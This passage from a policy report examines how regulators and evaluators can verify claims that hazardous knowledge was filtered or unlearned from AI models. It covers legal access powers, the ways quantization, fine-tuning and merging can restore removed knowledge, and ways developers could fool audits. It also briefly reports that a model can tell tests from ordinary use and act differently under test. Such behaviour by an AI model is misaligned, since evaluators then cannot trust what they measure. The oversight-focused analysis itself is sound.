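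China's rules deal with training data more directly. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, companies must file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. When officials inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, size, type and labelling rules of its training data and give technical support. If the provider refuses, officials can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

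These rules are mainly meant to control illegal and politically sensitive content, and their sampling requirements are set for that purpose. Under a 2024 technical standard, assessors must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. If one document in 100,000 were hazardous, a sample of that size would include a hazardous document only about 4% of the time. The Chinese authorities could ask for larger samples, since they can demand technical support, but the routine check would reveal almost nothing about how well a filter had removed weapons knowledge.

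| Law | Who may demand what | Trigger | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 101 | The Commission: documents, information and access to the model, from any provider on the EU market | A compliance check, or a suspected systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and removal from the market |
| California, SB 53 | The public and the state receive reports from large developers | A new model or a serious incident | $1 million per violation |
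| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A state office receives reports from large developers | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US, FTC | The agency: documents, answers and testimony, from companies under investigation | Suspected deception | A binding order, with fines for breaking it |
| US, Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | The Department of Energy: code, training data and weights, from developers of the most advanced systems | Planned release | At least $1 million a day |
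| UK | No body has powers specific to AI models | None | None |
| China, Interim Measures | Regulators: explanations of training data and technical support, from providers of public services | Filing or inspection | Suspension of the service |

### A doubtful filter, law by law

Suppose a company sells access to a closed model with systemic risk and says it filtered hazardous virology out of the training data. An academic then publishes ordinary prompts that draw surprisingly expert answers from the model. The filter may have failed, the company may not have run it on all the data, or the model may have derived the answers from related biology.

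The European Commission could proceed as follows:

1. It asks for the company's documentation and for the filter's definition, cut-off, error rates and removal log. It also asks the company to keep the removed documents and any saved versions of the model.
2. If the answers are vague, it orders access under Article 92 to the weights and to a version that does not refuse, with logging switched off.
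3. Its experts give the model a secret test and then a recovery test, using settings they fixed in advance.
4. They ask to search the training data for the passages that the model produced. The company may contest this step.
5. If the model proves dangerous, the Commission asks the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. If the written answers were misleading, it can also fine the company.

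The first request should ask the company to keep the removed documents, because nothing in Articles 91 to 93 expressly requires it to. The Commission also has no clear power to make the company train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. The Commission could end up with good evidence that the model is dangerous but poor evidence about why.

Other regulators would get less far with the same company.

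| Regulator | Filter and training data | Earlier or unfiltered version | Further training of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Descriptions and error rates; the full data is open to dispute | Arguable, if one exists | Probably, through access to the weights |
| California or New York | What the company publishes, or what a court orders it to produce | Only through a lawsuit | No express power |
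| FTC | Documents, logs and probably samples | Doubtful | No express power |
| Department of Energy, under the bill | Yes, the data is named | Not named | Probably, through access to the weights |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Chinese regulators | Source, size, type and labelling rules | Not named | Not named |

The last row does not apply if the company does not offer its model in China. The European and American rules also do not apply to a foreign developer that offers nothing in their markets, even though people there could still download its open weights.

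### Secrets on both sides

A developer cannot refuse a request from the European Commission merely because the answer is a trade secret, but the Commission must protect the secret. The Commission can require the company to justify each claim of secrecy for each document and to supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. SB 53 gives developers more discretion. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

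The regulator's own test questions are harder to keep secret. A company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence against it, which in a removal case may include the questions the model answered. Under the implementing regulation, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the full documents, on the Commission's premises if necessary. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, but it must weigh the harm to whoever submitted the document, not the danger to the public if a question about a weapon leaked. Internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel are exempt from disclosure, so questions they write themselves would probably be safer than questions from a hired expert, but the Commission may have to disclose some of them if it needs them to prove its case.

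### Evidence from insiders

Technical methods are worst at detecting a dataset that the developer never declared, but an employee may know about it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Those companies can file a formal complaint. They rarely see the training data, but they may notice that a model sold as lacking knowledge of a subject has a good deal of it.

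EU law protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, but its rules against dismissal would do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco. California's SB 53 is more useful there, because it bars large developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation. It also requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection would cover someone who evaluates models for weapons knowledge, but might not cover a data engineer who noticed that a folder had bypassed the filter. If it didn't, the engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

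A regulator can use a tip of this kind to work out which dataset to ask for instead of searching hundreds of terabytes, though the tip is rarely enough to prove that a claim is false. It also makes a vague answer riskier for the company, which doesn't know what the regulator has already heard.

### Whether regulators can use the access

Legal access is of little use to a regulator that cannot run the tests. By May 2026, before its enforcement powers applied, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without obtaining access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that only the British institute had tested the model directly. The institute had the staff and experience but could not compel access, and the Commission, which was about to gain that power, had much less experience.

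The Commission has since begun to catch up. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and its scientific panel has 60 members. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. These environments could eventually hold a model's weights for a recovery test, though a company would want strong assurances before sending something so valuable to a government computer. Until then, the Commission could use its right to demand access to the company's infrastructure and run the tests there.

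In November, several European non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about the same weakness. According to Uuk's summary, their letter said that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify declarations such as computing use and evaluation results. Checking a filter would take different specialists, including virologists who can judge whether a removed document was dangerous and engineers who can search a corpus without crashing the file system.

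## Whether the evidence still applies after the model changes

An evaluator's check of a removal claim applies to one version of the model. The developer then trains the model on newer data, compresses it to save money and connects it to new tools, while customers adapt it to their own business. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), public repositories hold millions of models, many of them adapted, merged or compressed copies of a fairly small number of base releases. Some of these changes can unintentionally bring back a removed capability.

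### Compression

Developers often compress a model's weights from 16 bits each to 8 or 4 so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. This process, called quantization, rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarser scale. It usually makes a model slightly worse, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that it can also restore unlearned knowledge.

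Researchers started with models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and used unlearning to remove that material. Methods designed to protect the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place, and 83% after the models were compressed to 4 bits. The table shows how closely some of the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the original text, where 100 is a perfect match.

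| Model | Full precision | Compressed to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned by raising its error on the novels while holding other answers steady | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned with the method published with WMDP | 14.2 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can erase such small changes. With N bits, the points on the scale are this far apart:

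spacing = largest weight / 2^(N − 1)

If the largest weight is 200, compression rounds weights to values that are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both round to 0, so the compressed unlearned model has the same weight as the compressed original. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so the change remains. In the experiments, compression to 8 bits made little difference.

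Developers can make larger changes to the model during unlearning, but this risks more damage. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened one method this way, the forgotten text mostly stayed forgotten after compression, but the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to 0.

Newer unlearning methods lose less of their effect after compression. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole change into small add-on matrices, which allows larger changes with less damage. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery of the removed knowledge with a method that alters only about 0.1% of the weights. In *KUDA* (2026), scores on the WMDP questions were about the same before and after compression to 8 or 4 bits. This is the most relevant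 result for removal claims, since the other tests used news and novels.

Compression can weaken unlearning somewhat, even with a resistant method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that compression raised one model's score on questions about news articles it had been made to forget by about 9 points, to 28.8. That was still below the 35.4 scored by a compressed model that had never trained on the articles. An auditor therefore has to test every compressed version of an unlearned model.

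Filtering the training data should be much less vulnerable to rounding, because rounding cannot add knowledge that the weights never contained. The last row of the table fits this, although that model was fine-tuned without certain novels rather than pretrained on filtered data.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on ordinary documents can undo the unlearning by accident. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models that had unlearned biology papers regained some of the knowledge in them after fine-tuning on general-purpose text. Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples was enough to undo most of the unlearning in their tests.

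Researchers disagree about which harmless data is most likely to restore removed capabilities. BLUR's results suggest that data on a closely related topic restores more of them. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure matters more than topic.

Yoon and colleagues took a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of the authors, and checked whether it could still give those ten authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked for other details about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions. With one unlearning method, the questions about the same authors restored no names even after many training steps, while the similarly worded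 questions restored names after a few. Yoon and colleagues found that training on sentences with the same structure changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten sentences would.

Yoon and colleagues also reran BLUR's comparison. BLUR had trained on each dataset for one full pass, so larger datasets got more training, and had measured recovery only at the end. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and scored the model after each one, most of the advantage of training on related topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter material, even "lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of the character.

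An evaluator who wants to know whether unlearning will survive ordinary use should fine-tune the model on harmless examples worded like the forget set, and test for the removed capability after every training step, because recovery can peak early and then fade. A customer training a support assistant on thousands of question-and-answer pairs might accidentally do something similar if the developer's forget set also consisted of questions and answers.

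Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the model less likely to recover the forgotten information. Their main tests used facts about invented authors, so it is unclear how much this would help with hazardous biology. Models trained on filtered data have held up better, since training them on Wikipedia text did not restore hazardous knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*.

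### New data, other models' text and merged weights

Further pretraining is the main threat to a filtered model. In the earlier example, one in 100,000 of the corpus's 10 billion documents is hazardous, and the filter misses 5% of those, leaving 5,000. If the developer later adds 500 million unfiltered documents, about 5,000 more of them will be hazardous, which doubles the amount of hazardous material while increasing the corpus by only 5%.

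One such update might not restore much. If the new documents were as long as the papers O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, they would total about 30 million tokens, a tenth of what those models withstood. But a developer may update a model many times, and a stronger model may learn more from each document. Blocklists also go out of date, so an inspector should remeasure the old filter's error rate on recent documents.

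Synthetic data counts as new data too, since an unfiltered model can pass on what the filter kept out. But a developer can train on another model's outputs to remove a capability. *Deep Ignorance* cites a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained models to imitate another model using only filtered data. Their models had at most 500 million parameters and were attacked for no more than 500 steps, so the experiment shows little about commercial models. Until there is better evidence, an inspector should treat synthetic text like unfiltered web data and ask which model wrote it.

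Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Suppose someone merges an unlearned model with the original:

merged weights = W₀ + α(W_u − W₀)

Here W₀ is the original model, W_u is the unlearned model and α is the unlearned model's share. With equal shares, only half of the change that unlearning made to the weights remains. People merge models this way for ordinary reasons. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere reports that merging a specialised model with its base can recover much of an ability that the specialised training had damaged, and *Model Merging* (2026) describes this as a common practice. These results concern ordinary skills, but the arithmetic is the same for an unlearned model.

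Merging two models that both lack a capability is probably safer. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) examines abilities and behaviours that appear as side effects of narrow training. The merged model kept most of a side effect that both original models had, but merging quickly weakened a side effect that only one had. No mixture of two models, each trained on a single task, matched the auditing ability of a model trained on both tasks together. This suggests merging two filtered models would not create the missing capability, although the study did not test removed knowledge.

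### Search tools and larger successors

Adding a search tool leaves the model's weights and their fingerprint unchanged, but it can make an earlier test of the model's abilities out of date. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model can use hazardous material from paper abstracts placed in its prompt. They suggest that a company could give only trusted users of a filtered model access to databases of dual-use knowledge. The company would then have two products built on the same weights, and a test of one would not cover the other.

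A deployed system may store documents, past conversations and earlier search results outside the model. Xu and colleagues warn that testing the model cannot show that information is gone from these places, or that it will stay gone after later updates. They put a "Maintain" stage after "Verify" in their account of how unlearning should work.

A larger successor needs new evidence even if the developer uses the same filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, since they learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering grew with model size in small models, but this trend may not continue at the successor's size. Leaving out cyber training again would be even weaker evidence that the successor lacks cyber skills,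 because Claude Opus 5 gained so much skill without it.

### How long each kind of evidence lasts

A check of the data filter covers the training corpus, so it remains useful after compression or harmless fine-tuning, but only if the developer also filters all the data it adds later. A check of unlearning covers one set of weights, and almost any change to them can make it outdated. A behavioural test covers one snapshot with one set of tools, so AISI's tests of an early snapshot of Opus 5 are only indirect evidence about the released model.

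The results of a recovery test stay valid somewhat longer because the evaluator has already tried to change the model. If 10,000 steps of training on hazardous papers did not restore a capability, a few hundred steps on a customer's invoices probably won't either. But this applies only to models derived from the tested weights, and to changes that resemble the evaluator's attack. For example, a recovery test that used only fine-tuning would not cover compression.

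An evaluator could use these differences to decide what to repeat after each change.

| Change | Filter evidence | Unlearning evidence | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Carries over | Lapses | Secret test on each compressed version |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Carries over once someone has checked the data | Lapses | Secret test and a short recovery test |
| Further pretraining | Carries over only if the filter screened the new data | Lapses | Sampling of the new data, secret test and recovery test |
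| Training on another model's outputs | Carries over only if the filter screened the outputs | Lapses | The same, plus a check of which model wrote them |
| Merging | Carries over only if every model in the merge has it | Lapses | Secret test and recovery test |
| New search tool or document store | Carries over for the weights, not for the whole system | Carries over for the weights, not for the whole system | Secret test with the tool switched on |
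| Larger successor | Only the filter's design carries over | Does not carry over | Everything |

To limit the cost, the evaluator could run a short secret test after every change and the full set only if the score rises by more than chance would likely explain. For example, if a model scores 28% on 300 questions, a second version with the same ability could score up to 7 points higher or lower, so a rise of 8 points would be a reasonable trigger for the full set.

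The evaluator should compare each version with the one that passed the full check, not with the version just before it. Otherwise, five updates that each added 3 points would raise the score by 15 points without triggering a check. The developer should also allow a full check at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, because better elicitation can reveal more ability in a model that has not changed.

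### Who has to report a change in Europe

The EU's AI Act treats a model's original developer differently from a company that modifies another company's model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, anything the original provider does to a model after the large pretraining run, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. PPC Land, a trade publication, adds that providers must keep their technical documentation current. A developer that trains a model on filtered data and later adds unfiltered data should therefore correct its description of the data.

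A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification must use more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields says that if a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a threshold of one-third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for others.

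These thresholds are far too high to catch the changes that could undo a removal. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the training run would be roughly 700,000 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their much smaller filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, and outsiders restored some of Evo 2's virus ability in less than an hour on one. Compressing a model takes very little computing. Without the thresholds, though, every small company that fine-tuned a chatbot would have to meet a model developer's obligations.

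A company that modifies a model enough to cross the threshold usually has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. But if the model it modified poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It would then have to assess whether its changes had brought back a dangerous capability.

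The Code of Practice exempts "similarly safe" models from external evaluation, which lets a signatory reuse evidence from a model that already complies with the code. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison uses benchmark results and other characteristics, such as the model's architecture, and the necessary information is usually available only for models from the same provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a signatory also doesn't have to publish a summary of the safety report for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

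This comparison could be badly misleading for removal claims. A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart have the same architecture, and Anthropic's pair performed about equally on ordinary benchmarks. If a developer filtered one model but not the next, the two could look equally safe unless the comparison included hazardous-knowledge tests and the training data. The Commission should therefore ask any developer that claims the exemption whether it used the same removal procedure on both models.

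For most modified models, the original developer is in the best position to report. It can see when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its service and can automatically run the short secret test before the customer uses the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the provider of a closed model can detect and revoke a harmful modification. The developer's contracts could also require customers to report the kind of data they used and any tools they connected.

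### From a base model to its successor

Suppose a developer sells access to a closed model and says that it filtered hazardous virology out of the pretraining data, and that it used unlearning to remove knowledge of how to write exploits.

In January, inspectors check the filter used for the base model and estimate that about 5,000 hazardous documents remain in the corpus. Evaluators run secret tests and recovery tests on both subjects. The inspection and tests provide evidence for both claims. The developer also publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.

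In the first update, in April, the developer fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations and starts serving a 4-bit version. The inspectors look through the new training data and find no virology, so the filter evidence still applies. They have to retest the exploit claim at both levels of precision. Suppose the full-precision model scores 27% on the secret cyber test, compared with 26% in January, but the 4-bit version scores 48%. The developer would then have to withdraw the 4-bit version or repeat the unlearning with a method whose effects survive compression.

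In the second update, in August, the developer trains the model on 500 million recent web pages and adds a search tool. The inspectors sample the new pages and confirm that the filter screened them. They also find that the filter misses several techniques published that spring, so the developer updates it and retrains the model from the April version. The evaluators then repeat the secret tests with the search tool on and off, and repeat both recovery tests because the weights have changed. With the tool on, the virology score is well above January's. The developer can still say that it filtered the data, but it can no longer use January's score to show that the product lacks the ability.

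In September, a drug company fine-tunes the August model on 50,000 of its own documents through the developer's service. The company uses far too little computing to become a provider under the AI Act, so the developer runs the tests and reports the results. The fine-tuning may have accidentally undone the unlearning, as any fine-tuning might. The company's documents also include virology papers, which the developer's filter would have removed. The company may have good reasons to use them, but the developer's virology claim no longer applies to this version.

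The following year, the developer trains a successor model with five times as much computing on a new corpus. It reuses the filter and asks to skip the external evaluation, arguing that the two models are similarly safe. The regulator should refuse unless the developer can show comparable results on hazardous-knowledge tests. Inspectors have to measure the filter's errors on the new corpus, and evaluators have to repeat the secret and recovery tests. The developer also has to repeat the unlearning, and evidence from the old model's weights doesn't show that it worked on the new ones.

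### Models that anyone can download

This scheme depends on the developer being able to test and withdraw new versions. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot test or withdraw other people's copies. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Models can be altered quickly, and the altered versions can spread widely. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report, quotes the creator of one tool for removing refusals as saying that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Those models had lost their refusals rather than regained removed knowledge, but nobody could have required their makers to repeat a safety test.

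No one can enforce later checks on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a claim that a capability was removed has to be about how much effort it would take to bring it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes training data curation as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign after modification. It also says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult enough.

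A claim that a model resists malicious fine-tuning has to state how much training it covers. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines six defences against such fine-tuning and finds that they erode as training continues. The person modifying the model decides when to stop, so a result that holds for 100 steps may not hold for 1,000. The paper cites advice to double the length of an attack and check that its success does not increase. An evaluator who does this in a recovery test can see whether the score has levelled off or is still rising when training stops.

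A useful claim might read, "After 300 million tokens of training on virology papers, at any of 20 combinations of settings, the model scored no more than 5 points above its starting score on a secret test." The developer should make a separate statement about compressed copies, which anyone can produce without training the model further. Outsiders can then repeat the test on the published weights and try more training.

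The developer should give the attack budget in tokens and training steps as well as dollars, because the same attack costs less as chips get cheaper. Even a budget in tokens can become outdated if somebody publishes better training material or a more efficient method. Outsiders therefore need to keep testing the published file for as long as people use it, even though the file stays the same.

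## What must still be taken on the developer's word

Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. To check most other parts of a removal claim, outsiders depend on material from the developer, such as a test version of the model, a checkpoint, a folder of training data or a written answer. That material can be misleading because of honest error, selective disclosure or deception.

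An honest error is a false claim that the developer believes, perhaps because its filter skipped documents in Korean or an engineer loaded the wrong checkpoint. In selective disclosure, the developer says only true things but leaves out something that would change the outsider's mind, such as four failed tests before the successful one. In deception, the developer says something it knows to be false or stages the evidence.

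A competent second check will often catch an honest error, because nobody is trying to hide it. To catch selective disclosure, the outsider has to choose what to examine or get a complete list of what the developer chose from. Deception is the hardest to catch, because catching it requires evidence that the developer had no chance to prepare. Financial auditors also distinguish sharply between error and fraud, according to Brundage and colleagues.

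Selective disclosure is safer for a developer than lying. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, assume that companies do not want to be caught in a false statement, and point out that a company can describe even a deliberate manipulation truthfully in vague terms such as "post-processing" or "model search".

### Which model answers the evaluator

In April 2025, Meta entered "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on LMArena, a public ranking of chat models, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking, and changed its rules. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares this case to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests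 and changed the engine settings so that the cars polluted far less in the laboratory than on the road.

Volkswagen put emissions defeat devices in 11 million vehicles, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between lab and road emissions by measuring emissions on the road instead of relying on Volkswagen's account of how its cars behaved. When regulators asked about the discrepancy, the company gave false or incomplete reasons that sounded technical.

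The nearest equivalent for a closed model is to buy access as an ordinary customer and compare its answers with those from the official test. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that shows auditors one model and later switches to another. The new model has to give the same answers to the auditors' earlier questions, because the auditors could repeat them. An evaluator should therefore keep asking the same questions after the official test ends.

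Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how likely such checks are to succeed. The auditor already knows the true answers to k of the n test questions, perhaps from asking them through the public service. If the provider alters m of its answers, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check question. Suppose a model would get 160 of 400 questions right, and the developer changes 48 of those answers to bring the score down from 40% to 28%. With 20 check questions that the developer cannot recognise, the evaluator has a 92% chance of catching it. If the developer recognises half of them, the chance falls to 71%.

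Godinot and colleagues studied programs that give yes-or-no decisions, but a language model may word its answer differently each time, so one mismatch is weak evidence. The public version may also refuse the hazardous questions, which limits the comparison to harmless questions on related subjects.

Godinot and colleagues also propose making the provider answer a much larger set of questions and fix its answers in advance. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to look up some of the answers without revealing which ones. To be sure of passing, a dishonest provider would have to falsify many more answers. In a weapons test, however, the evaluator could not keep the hazardous questions secret, because the developer would see the whole set.

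Other researchers check a model's ordinary answers for signs that it has been swapped, mainly to catch resellers that charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one such audit flagged 78% of cases in which the provider had swapped the base model, and 8% of cases in which it had only made a small change to the randomness setting. The same method could tell apart two versions of one model served at different numerical precision (an AUC of 1.00), but did much less well on another model (0.67). Changes in precision matter for unlearning because compressing a model this way can bring back what the developer removed.

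*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider is harder to catch if it substitutes another model on only a small share of requests. An auditor who has the weights can run the advertised model and compare its answers with the provider's, but must allow for legitimate differences in how providers set up the same model. Substitution is even harder to detect when a provider serves the pre-removal checkpoint instead of the unlearned model. The two should differ mostly on hazardous subjects, so comparing ordinary answers might not show which one a customer is using.

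A developer might pass on a misleading test result in good faith. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) allows for providers that serve the wrong model by accident, and Ferrara argues that a model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. One study Ferrara cites found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell tests from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.83.

### What the developer shows and leaves out

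Inspectors who reveal what they are looking for give a company the chance to remove it. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams while Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

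A developer that knew which pathogens an inspector planned to search for could do the same with training data, just by deleting the documents about them from the copy in the clean room. The inspector can detect the change if the developer has already published a commitment to the training set. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines a related trick and ways to detect it. In that trick, the audited company manipulates the mix of data that auditors see.

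Experiments that the developer never reports are harder to find. Chou and colleagues compare two ways of producing a favourable model, which they call hard and soft manipulation. In hard manipulation, a company edits the finished model's parameters directly. In soft manipulation, it trains many reasonable versions and keeps the one that gives the answer the company wants.

| What the auditor has | Edited parameters | Undisclosed search for a favourable version |
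|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Also black-box testing | Missed | Missed |
| Also training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| Also a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

Soft manipulation passes even when the auditor retrains the model from the disclosed data and code, because the result matches and the files contain no record of the discarded versions. Chou and colleagues demonstrated both methods on models that predict outcomes such as loan repayment and income, which are far simpler than language models. They could also reverse a model's estimate of how climate change affects wildfires.

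A developer could make removal look more complete than it is, without any unusual training, by choosing which version of the model to release. Suppose it produces 20 unlearned versions with slightly different settings, and their scores on a hazardous-knowledge test vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest score would be about 5 or 6 points below the average. If the developer released that version, the model and its reported score would both be genuine, but the model would probably score higher on a new test. To rule this out, a regulator could require the developer to register in advance how many versions it will train and how it will choose between them. Testing the released model on a new secret test would also help.

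Samadi (2026) suggests in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* giving a developer little or no credit for work it has not reported, even though the work may exist. Samadi also rates a document's quality separately from confidence in its evidence, because a well-organised system card can rest on tests that no outsider has seen.

### Definitions and dates

The developer usually decides what counts as hazardous. If it defines hazardous virology as material about 20 named viruses, its filter could catch every such document and still leave in material about a close relative that is just as dangerous. The developer would report very low error rates, and an inspector using the same definition would confirm them.

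With unlearning, the developer can also choose what counts as forgetting. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, notes that researchers have no agreed definition. A model may pass one kind of check and fail another, and the developer can choose the one it passes. This is worse if the developer also calculates the result, or trains the model on the statistic it later presents as evidence. A developer can also keep its definition of success private, as OpenAI did when it declined to show METR its thresholds for gpt-oss.

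The developer also decides when evaluators can start and stop. If evaluators lose access when a newer version comes out, nobody else can repeat their work on the old one. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same model even after the developer has replaced it. This would also make it harder for a developer to report only its best runs. A system can also change while researchers still have access to it. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

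### What each kind of evidence catches

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it would catch | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test through the developer's service | The evaluator, using the model that the developer supplies | Honest error | That customers get the same model, and that it was not hiding ability |
| Secret test in an enclave | The evaluator, on weights with a signed fingerprint | Honest error, and a swapped model if outsiders can check the fingerprint of the released one | The chip maker, and the quality of the questions |
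| Recovery test by an outsider with the weights | The evaluator | Honest error, selective reporting of scores, and some hidden ability | That these are the released weights, if the model is closed |
| Recovery test by the developer | The developer | Honest error, if the developer tries hard | The choice of data and settings, and any runs it did not report |
| Comparison with a pre-removal checkpoint or unfiltered twin | The evaluator, using two models from the developer | Honest error about whether the procedure had an effect | That the reference model is genuine |
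| Inspection of the data and filter | The inspector, using files from the developer | Honest error, and selective samples if the inspector draws them | That the developer used no other data |
| Training records and proofs | The developer's computers | Later changes to the files, and some false records | Undeclared training, and the software or chip that signs the records |
| Review by consent | The reviewer, mostly from the developer's documents | Honest error within the agreed scope | Everything outside that scope |
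| Answers that a regulator demands | The developer's staff and lawyers | Selective disclosure, if the questions are precise | That the answers are true, though a false one risks a fine |
| A report from an employee | Somebody who saw the work | Any of the three | That somebody knew and was willing to speak |

Most of these methods catch honest errors and few catch deception. An employee's report might, but a regulator cannot arrange for one in advance.

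### How much a pass should change an outsider's mind

Invented numbers make it easier to see what the developer's choices cost. Suppose that an outsider believes, before any testing, that a removal has a 70% chance of having worked. The outsider writes a test that a model passes 95% of the time if the removal worked and 30% of the time if it failed. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the outsider's belief should become

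(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.755 ≈ 88%

Now suppose that the developer chose the test, and that a model passes it 80% of the time even if the removal failed. The same pass gives

0.665 / (0.665 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 73%

Passing the test has raised the outsider's belief that the capabilities were removed by only 3 points instead of 18. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a guide to arguing that a system is safe, weighs evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its counterclaim. If models usually pass a test even when removal has failed, the test is poor at distinguishing successful removal from failed removal, however difficult its questions look.

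The developer can also get this result without an easy test, by running several fair tests and publishing only a pass. If a failed removal passes the outsider's kind of test 30% of the time, it will pass at least one of four independent tests 76% of the time, and at least one of five 83% of the time. The published result would be fair taken alone, but the outsider should give it about as much weight as a pass on the easy test.

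A second test helps much less if it has the same weakness as the first. Suppose two institutes test a helpful-only version of the model supplied by the developer. If training away the refusals damaged the model's skill in biology, both will see low scores whether or not the removal worked. Suppose also that 90% of the failed removals that pass the first institute's test would pass the second's. The second test would then catch only 10% of the failures the first missed.

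| Evidence (invented numbers) | Chance of this result if the removal worked | Chance if it failed | Belief that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 70% |
| One pass | 95% | 30% | 88% |
| Two independent passes | 90% | 9% | 96% |
| Two passes that share the developer's material | 90% | 27% | 89% |

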